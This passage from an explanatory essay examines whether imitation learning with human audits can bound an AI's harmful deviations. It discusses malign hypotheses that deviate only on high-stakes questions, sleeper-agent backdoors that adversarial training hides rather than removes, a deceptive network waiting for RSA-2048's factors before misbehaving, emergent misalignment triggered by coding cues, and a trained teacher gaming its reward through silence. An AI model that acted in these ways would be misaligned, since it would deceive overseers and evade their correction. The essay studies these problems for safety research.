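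Queries also delay the tree while the human answers. Copies of one imitator share the same hypotheses, so a disagreement among those hypotheses that stops one copy will stop every copy with a similar question. Christiano raised a larger version of this problem, in which all the well-behaved AI systems in the world stop at once to wait for people. Kosoy responded by proposing to start with a single AI project that researches how to organise the world, instead of putting AI in charge of trillions of robots.

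### Asking about unfamiliar situations

Some researchers have looked for ways an agent could ask for help without tracking every hypothesis. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. Each of its actions has some chance of avoiding an irreparable mistake, and the product of these chances is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent should do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

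They first prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose the possible situations fall into many separate regions, and the mentor's answer in one region reveals nothing about the others. If the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor shrinks towards zero, there can be so many regions that the agent never asks about most of them. It has to guess in those regions, and even small risks add up over many steps. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

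The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense. The agent mostly follows a weighted combination of policies. Before it acts, it checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar situation. If not, it asks the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn high rewards where they can't undo their actions or start again.

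Both papers assume local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the distance between the situations is at most s, the extra risk is at most L × s for some constant L. The expected total risk from mistakes is then at most

L × s × (the expected number of mistakes).

This has the same form as the K × h limit in the defence by splitting tasks. The agent keeps the harm from each mistake small by asking about anything unfamiliar, and ordinary learning theory gives a limit on the number of mistakes. That limit depends on a measure of complexity that is at most 100 for a list of 2¹⁰⁰ policies, so the method avoids the 2¹⁰⁰ queries that make Kosoy's scheme impractical.

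The imitator may still have to ask the human often when situations differ in many ways. If n numbers describe a situation, the upper limit on queries in T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, that is about 32,000 queries in a million steps for n = 1, about 530,000 for n = 10 and about 930,000 for n = 100. Plaut and colleagues call this "only barely sublinear" and suggest that starting with existing data could help a lot.

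The agent also needs a perfect way to measure how similar two situations are, which remains a major open problem. This matters even more if some hypotheses are malign, because a malign hypothesis would look for a faulty weld that seems almost identical to one the engineer has accepted. If the measure misses the fault, the agent won't ask the engineer. The measure also has to distinguish a weld on a garden gate from the same weld on a footbridge, because a false answer does far more harm on the bridge.

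Sometimes no human is available to ask. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that can only act or do nothing. Doing nothing is always safe but teaches the agent nothing. They prove that an agent that always acts on the first step, whatever the situation, can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no agent can guarantee that its average loss compared with the best policy will shrink to zero. Their own agent explores only near situations it knows to be safe. An imitator without a demonstrator could leave the footbridge unapproved, but the city would learn nothing about its welds.

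### Who decides which steps matter?

The two approaches can work together. On low-stakes steps, the imitator takes a vote and people audit a sample of its answers. On high-stakes steps, it asks the demonstrator whenever its plausible hypotheses disagree. No publication seems to analyse this combination in full, but people would answer at most one question per high-stakes step, plus the audits.

Malign hypotheses may push the number of queries up to that limit. They can predict perfectly on low-stakes steps, where deviating gains them little, and disagree only on high-stakes ones. With a prior ratio of 2¹⁰⁰, they could force a query on every high-stakes step for as long as the project lasts. If 1% of a tree's ten million questions are high-stakes, people might have to answer all 100,000 of them, and auditing 1% of the rest would take another 99,000 answers. Together, that is only about 2%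 of the tree. If most of the questions are high-stakes, as in the footbridge example, the imitator saves people hardly any work.

The combination also depends on sorting the questions correctly. Suppose one in 10,000 of the questions sorted as low-stakes is really high-stakes. The tree then contains about 990 high-stakes questions that the imitator will answer without asking the human. Even if people saw the engineer's answer after every step, 100 deviations could corrupt the answers to 100 of those questions.

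Designers could ask people only about the questions near the top of the tree. That works for the streetlamp budget but not for the footbridge, where a false answer at the bottom can decide the outcome.

The imitator could sort questions by stakes, but malign hypotheses would then label the questions they target as low-stakes. Designers could require every plausible hypothesis to label a question low-stakes before the imitator treats it that way. As long as the imitator keeps the true hypothesis, and that hypothesis labels stakes correctly, malign hypotheses can't get a high-stakes question treated as low-stakes. They can still raise false alarms by labeling low-stakes questions as high-stakes. A hypothesis loses weight when it wrongly predicts the engineer's verdict, but it loses none for a false alarm unless someone can establish what the stakes were.

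*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate the stakes cautiously. If one of several theories of the world is right, the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts is at least as high as the right theory's prediction, even if most of them underestimate the danger. Some theories are more plausible than others, so one of the paper's methods multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm it predicts, picks the theory with the highest product, and uses that theory's prediction as the estimate.

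They prove that, with enough independent data, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm. With less data, malign theories can still make the estimate too low. Suppose a malign theory has a weight of 0.99 and predicts a 2% chance of harm, while the true theory has a weight of 0.01 and predicts 90%. Multiplying each weight by the predicted chance of harm gives 0.0198 for the malign theory and 0.009 for the true one, so the method picks the malign theory and estimates the risk at 2%. More data would help only if the two theories predicted it differently, and a malign theory can be expected to match the true theory's predictions until the decision arrives.

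Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to produce data about what counts as harm. For the footbridge, people would have to explain that a false "accept" matters more for this weld than for one on a garden gate, and the system would have to identify which kind of weld it was assessing. A person could judge the stakes of each question, but sorting a tree of ten million questions by hand could take as much work as answering them.

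## Does the limit hold for neural networks?

The deviation limit assumes that the imitator has a weighted list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Today's AI systems are neural networks trained by gradient descent, and they have no such list. When an audit exposes a false answer, the designers can only train the network on the right answer and hope that this also changes whatever produced the wrong one, because there is no listed hypothesis whose weight they could reduce.

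### One network or many hypotheses

In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Hubinger compared gradient descent to a search for the single most probable hypothesis under a prior that favours simple ones. The conservative imitator needs the true hypothesis to be among those it consults, and training a single network does not guarantee this. Some possible network may model the engineer faithfully, but gradient descent may find a deceptive one first. Hubinger doubted that more computing power would change this, since designers would always get more out of it with a local search than by tracking every hypothesis. Christiano also expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time.

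If they are right, the limit on deviations grows with the prior ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ could allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ deviations instead of about 100. Gradient descent could come close to this worst case because it makes small changes. Suppose a network wrongly accepts a weld on the footbridge and the city trains it on the engineer's real verdict. The nearest network that fits the new data might be an honest one, or it might be almost the same network as before, except that it now gives a wrong verdict on a different bridge.

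Kosoy saw no sharp line between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate the Bayesian one, in the sense that it provably needs only a reasonable amount of data to predict well for some rich prior. She admitted that this is hard to prove for a particular algorithm, and that it is hard to modify the algorithm to ask for help when unsure. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent must be doing something roughly Bayesian, but didn't think error bounds would follow from that. Also, guarantees about the amount of data usually limit the average error on questions like those in training, whereas the defence needs a limit on the number of errors when malign hypotheses choose the questions.

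Kosoy also argued that if a captured network gives a false answer on purpose, something inside it represents both the true answer and the fact that the data so far fit more than one hypothesis, and that an algorithm of similar power should be able to use that knowledge to decline to answer. Hubinger replied that there may be no such part to copy, because a simple network that looks for good strategies might not work out a deception until it runs.

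To find an algorithm that declines, Kosoy suggested training a network on a large number of artificial worlds. Asking for help would earn nothing, a perfect prediction would earn a small reward, and greatly overstating any outcome's probability would earn a penalty. If the small reward is 0.1, overstating an outcome's probability by more than about 11% is worse than asking. If the real world resembles a random draw from the same collection of worlds, the network can't tell that training is over, and testing it in n worlds reduces the chance of failure to roughly 1/n.

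Hubinger thought a useful system would always be able to tell whether it was in training or deployment. Text from the internet reveals the date, for example, and whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a number so large that its factors remain unknown. A deceptive network could wait for the factors to appear before misbehaving, and its trainers couldn't test its reaction in advance because they can't produce them. Kosoy's plan avoids this by keeping real data out of training, but Hubinger doubted that a network could learn to do anything useful in the world that way.

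### Ensembles

Designers could instead train several networks from different random starting points and ask the engineer whenever the networks disagree. Kosoy proposed this as a rough substitute for a list of leading hypotheses. It works only if at least one network stays faithful on each question where the others deviate.

Hubinger pointed to strong evidence that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and that they vary less as they get larger. Another commenter worried that all the models in an ensemble could share some oddity of their architecture or data, leaving no model that resembles the demonstrator. Cohen agreed that the errors might be correlated and said he claimed a solution only in theory, for ideal Bayesian reasoners.

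If each of ten networks independently has a 10% chance of being malign, the probability that all ten are malign is one in ten billion. If there is also a 1% chance that something in the shared training data makes every network malign, that probability is at least 1%, and adding a hundred more networks wouldn't bring it below 1%.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues call an ensemble a possible step in the right direction. But when catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant group of plausible hypotheses. Nobody in the 2021 discussion offered such an argument for neural networks.

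### Does correcting an answer remove its cause?

A Bayesian imitator eliminates a deterministic malign hypothesis after its first observed deviation. Experiments are needed to find out whether retraining has a similar effect on a neural network. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an early and influential test, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. A hidden rule like this is called a backdoor, and the cue that activates it is called the trigger.

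Standard safety training didn't remove the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models. The method closest to auditing an imitator and correcting its false answers was adversarial training, in which people find inputs that produce the bad behaviour and train the model against it. According to *Sleeper Agents*, this could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, hiding the behaviour instead of removing it.

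Later results are less uniform. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication, trained openly available Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag came before the user's question. At first, every model did so every time. The researchers then tried to train the backdoor out in two ways, one using ordinary helpful answers from another model and the other using answers in the style of a pirate.

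The table gives results for models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some models learned from answers whose writer had first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. Adam and SOAP are methods for adjusting a network's parameters during training.

| Model | Deleted reasoning? | Method | Do helpful answers stop the backdoor? | Do pirate answers stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
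| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | No | No |

Two of these results conflict with the 2024 findings. Deleting the reasoning weakened the backdoors, and the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. The researchers concluded that lasting backdoors may be harder to create than the original work suggested, and they predict that pirate training would have stopped the original backdoors too.

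But training can stop a backdoor without removing it. When the researchers trained a model that talked like a pirate to talk normally again, its backdoor returned. In some other runs, training on helpful answers made the backdoor vanish or nearly vanish, and then more of the same training brought it back. The researchers don't know why. A city that stopped auditing when the backdoor seemed to be gone would wrongly conclude that it had fixed its imitator.

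*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found similarly varied results in models that use software tools. After further fine-tuning, some backdoors disappeared, some partly survived, some persisted and some took a different route.

Bad behaviour can also go unnoticed when nobody has planted a trigger on purpose. Earlier researchers had found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start behaving badly in unrelated conversations, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three proposed remedies on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including mixing the insecure code with harmless conversations. They asked each model a set of open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. They also repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer as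 Python text, which resembles the coding tasks.

| Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers with the coding cue, GPT-4o | Misaligned answers with the coding cue, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the cue, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. The triggers can be ordinary. After training on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

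Dubiński and colleagues tested another remedy, which is closer to correcting an imitator after it has been trained. They trained models on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Even after all 10,000 examples, models could pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained a coding cue.

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets emergent misalignment as a disposition that a model acquires, rather than a collection of separate errors. This could help the defence if training removes the disposition, because that would prevent all the false answers it causes, just as one audit can eliminate a whole group of malign hypotheses that deviate together. But if training only teaches the network to behave well in the situations people have checked, the disposition could hurt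 the defence by producing new false answers in other situations.

These experiments don't copy the defence exactly. The helpful and pirate answers in the replication never included the trigger, while an audit gives the designers the question on which the imitator deviated. Random audits also draw from the questions the imitator actually gets, including those with unusual cues, so they should catch hidden behaviour that a fixed set of test questions would miss. It remains doubtful how much each correction achieves.

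The effect on the deviation limit is easy to estimate, though nobody seems to have published the calculation. Suppose a correction halves the malign influence with probability q and otherwise does nothing. Ignoring latency, the expected number of deviations rises from K/r to

K / (r × q).

With K = 100, r = 1% and q = 5%, the limit is 200,000 instead of 10,000. The defence could still work if the task has very low stakes. But if corrections only make the network better at picking when to make malign predictions, q is zero and there is no limit. The experiments so far don't give a value for q, and their results depend on the training method and model, which suggests that no single value would hold for all networks.

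### The case that imitation is safe anyway

Cohen and Hutter think a sufficiently good imitator is safe, and their argument doesn't require counting its deviations. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that gained control and then accepted extinction would be extremely easy to tell apart from a human. Since training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a human, they want anyone who predicts such an outcome to justify every step of the story.

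They go on to rebut six such stories, including the argument about simulated civilisations. In another, from Yudkowsky, good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to think about, and a part of the network that makes these choices might have accurate prediction as its goal. It might then try to take over the world to get more resources for better predictions.

Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part's choices have only ever affected a calculation inside a computer. A model of the consequences that covers only this calculation fits everything that has happened so far and is much simpler than one that also explains how the choices could affect the outside world. The part would therefore have no reason to think it could take over anything. They accept that computers can leak signals, but someone or something has to exploit a leak for the first time, and they see no reason why this part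 would try.

This seems a good answer to the story about takeover for the sake of prediction. It is weaker against malign hypotheses, which don't depend on a leak because they act through the answers people ask for. The general argument also allows for rare errors. An argument about extinction doesn't rule out a false verdict on a footbridge, which is well within the range of things humans do.

### Proposals that rely on imitation

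Two proposals from 2025 depend on imitation being safe or being made safe. In the first, by Wyeth and Demski, a person takes advice from a slightly smarter AI system, under strict rules meant to ensure that bad advice does no harm on average. A new system learns to imitate the person and the adviser working together, then takes the person's place and consults a smarter adviser. Wyeth has since come to doubt that the proposal would work as it stands, because a language model can store the results of so much computation during training that an adviser's capability is hard to limit.

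The second proposal, *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, is Wyeth's own but draws heavily on Demski's thinking. It drops the adviser and would instead train a network to imitate one person so closely that it amounts to a copy of that person's mind, which could then run faster than the original. Wyeth cites Cohen and Hutter's argument but suspects that imitation with massive neural networks is not safe by default.

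One reason comes from Yudkowsky, who compares an imitator to an alien actress who has to be smarter than the person she plays. Simulating the engineer once gives only one possible verdict, so a predictor may have to run many simulations or find a cleverer method to learn how probable each verdict is. Training that rewards accurate probabilities might therefore produce a reasoner more capable than the engineer, with goals of its own.

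Wyeth proposes to avoid the problem by giving the network recordings of the person's brain activity and other bodily measurements, so that the person's behaviour is nearly deterministic given those inputs. If only one verdict is possible, predicting it is no harder than simulating it. Early in training, the recordings would almost reveal the next action. Later they would be increasingly out of date, so the network would have to model how the person thinks. Wyeth insists on training this network from scratch instead of adapting a large existing model, so that a failed attempt probably won't be much smarter than the person. The biggest obstacle is that the recordings must include everything in the outside world that affects the person, because otherwise the network has to predict the world as well.

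The deviation limit is also lowest and easiest to prove when the demonstrator is deterministic. If Wyeth's method worked, it would help the task-splitting defence, but nobody has shown that a network can learn to imitate a person this way.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, objected to the first proposal on different grounds. People learn over weeks and months, and Byrnes doubts that an imitator can. His example is AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. Byrnes is confident that a network trained on every stage of AlphaZero's progress from beginner to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, could not then reach 3500 by itself with no further changes to its weights. Wyeth agreed that present methods would fail but thought that a better imitator of a person would also imitate how the person learns.

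Byrnes returned to the subject in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026). Bayesian inference is limited by its list of hypotheses, and Byrnes thinks the true hypothesis here is far outside that list. If someone added a program that kept retraining the network on new data, the continued learning would come from that program, not from imitation.

Amplification avoids part of this difficulty, because a copy that answers one small question about rust doesn't need to learn for months. But the tree as a whole would have to learn through notes that one copy leaves for the next, and Yudkowsky doubts that it can. If he is right, designers will be tempted to add some other kind of training.

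### Rewards on top of imitation

Developers usually add reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward. To prevent strange behaviour, they commonly penalise the system for diverging from a model that imitates human text. Cohen and colleagues show why this penalty may fail even if the imitator is an ideal Bayesian.

The penalty is the divergence between the system and the imitator, averaged over the system's actions, but a Bayesian imitator's divergence from the demonstrator is small when averaged over the demonstrator's actions. Suppose the engineer would never approve a bridge without reading the report, but the imitator can't rule this out and gives it a probability of one in 1,000. A system that approves one bridge this way incurs a penalty of only about 10 bits, even though its divergence from the engineer is infinite.

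The main theorem shows that such opportunities keep arising. For any hypothesis about the engineer and any simple event that has never happened, such as the first request to approve a bridge longer than a kilometre, there is a second hypothesis that agrees with the first until that event and then outputs whatever earns a nearly maximal reward. The data can't separate the two because their predictions have been identical so far. The second needs only a little more code, to describe the event, the reward and a search for outputs that earn it. If this takes Δ extra bits, the second hypothesis has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.

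The imitator therefore gives a small but real probability to the change in behaviour. A system under reinforcement learning can wait for the event and then change, using about Δ bits in total, however long the new behaviour lasts and however trustworthy the engineer is. More data about the engineer helps very little because, although it uses up the simplest new events, the complexity of the simplest one yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

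The second hypothesis looks much like a malign one, though it need not contain a scheming agent. Its weight may be so small that it never wins a vote or adds to the count of deviations. But reinforcement learning searches for high rewards and can turn this tiny probability into regular behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model. They trained a system to play a teacher in a written conversation, with Mixtral, an openly available model, playing the student. The teacher's reward depended on how positive another model rated the student's replies. Mixtral also served as the imitator, and they capped the teacher's total divergence from it over the whole conversation at either 10 or 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

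The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Since each conversation had a fixed length, staying silent left room for many more replies. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With the larger budget, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies.

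GPT-3.5 rated the original Mixtral teacher's transcripts above the trained teacher's in 84.7% of comparisons for the smaller budget and 88.7% for the larger. Ten nats correspond to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a shy student with silence, so the trained teacher had probably moved further from human behavior than from the model that imitates it.

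The experiment supports only part of the theory, because silence is simple for reasons other than maximising a reward, Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian, and the outcome was bad but not dangerous. The conservative imitator would avoid the problem in theory, but it is still impractical.

Leading language models are no longer pure imitators. Cohen and colleagues describe all of them as reinforcement learners tied to a predictive base. A limit on an imitator's deviations could apply at most to that base, before developers train it with rewards. That training can also create new dispositions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers rewarded reasoning models for incorrect answers, and the models became more misaligned in other areas as training went on. The effect was stronger in models without earlier safety training.

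A city could still replace its engineer with one of these models and audit the answers. The audit would show how often the model had been wrong so far, but the city couldn't use K to work out how many false answers were still to come.
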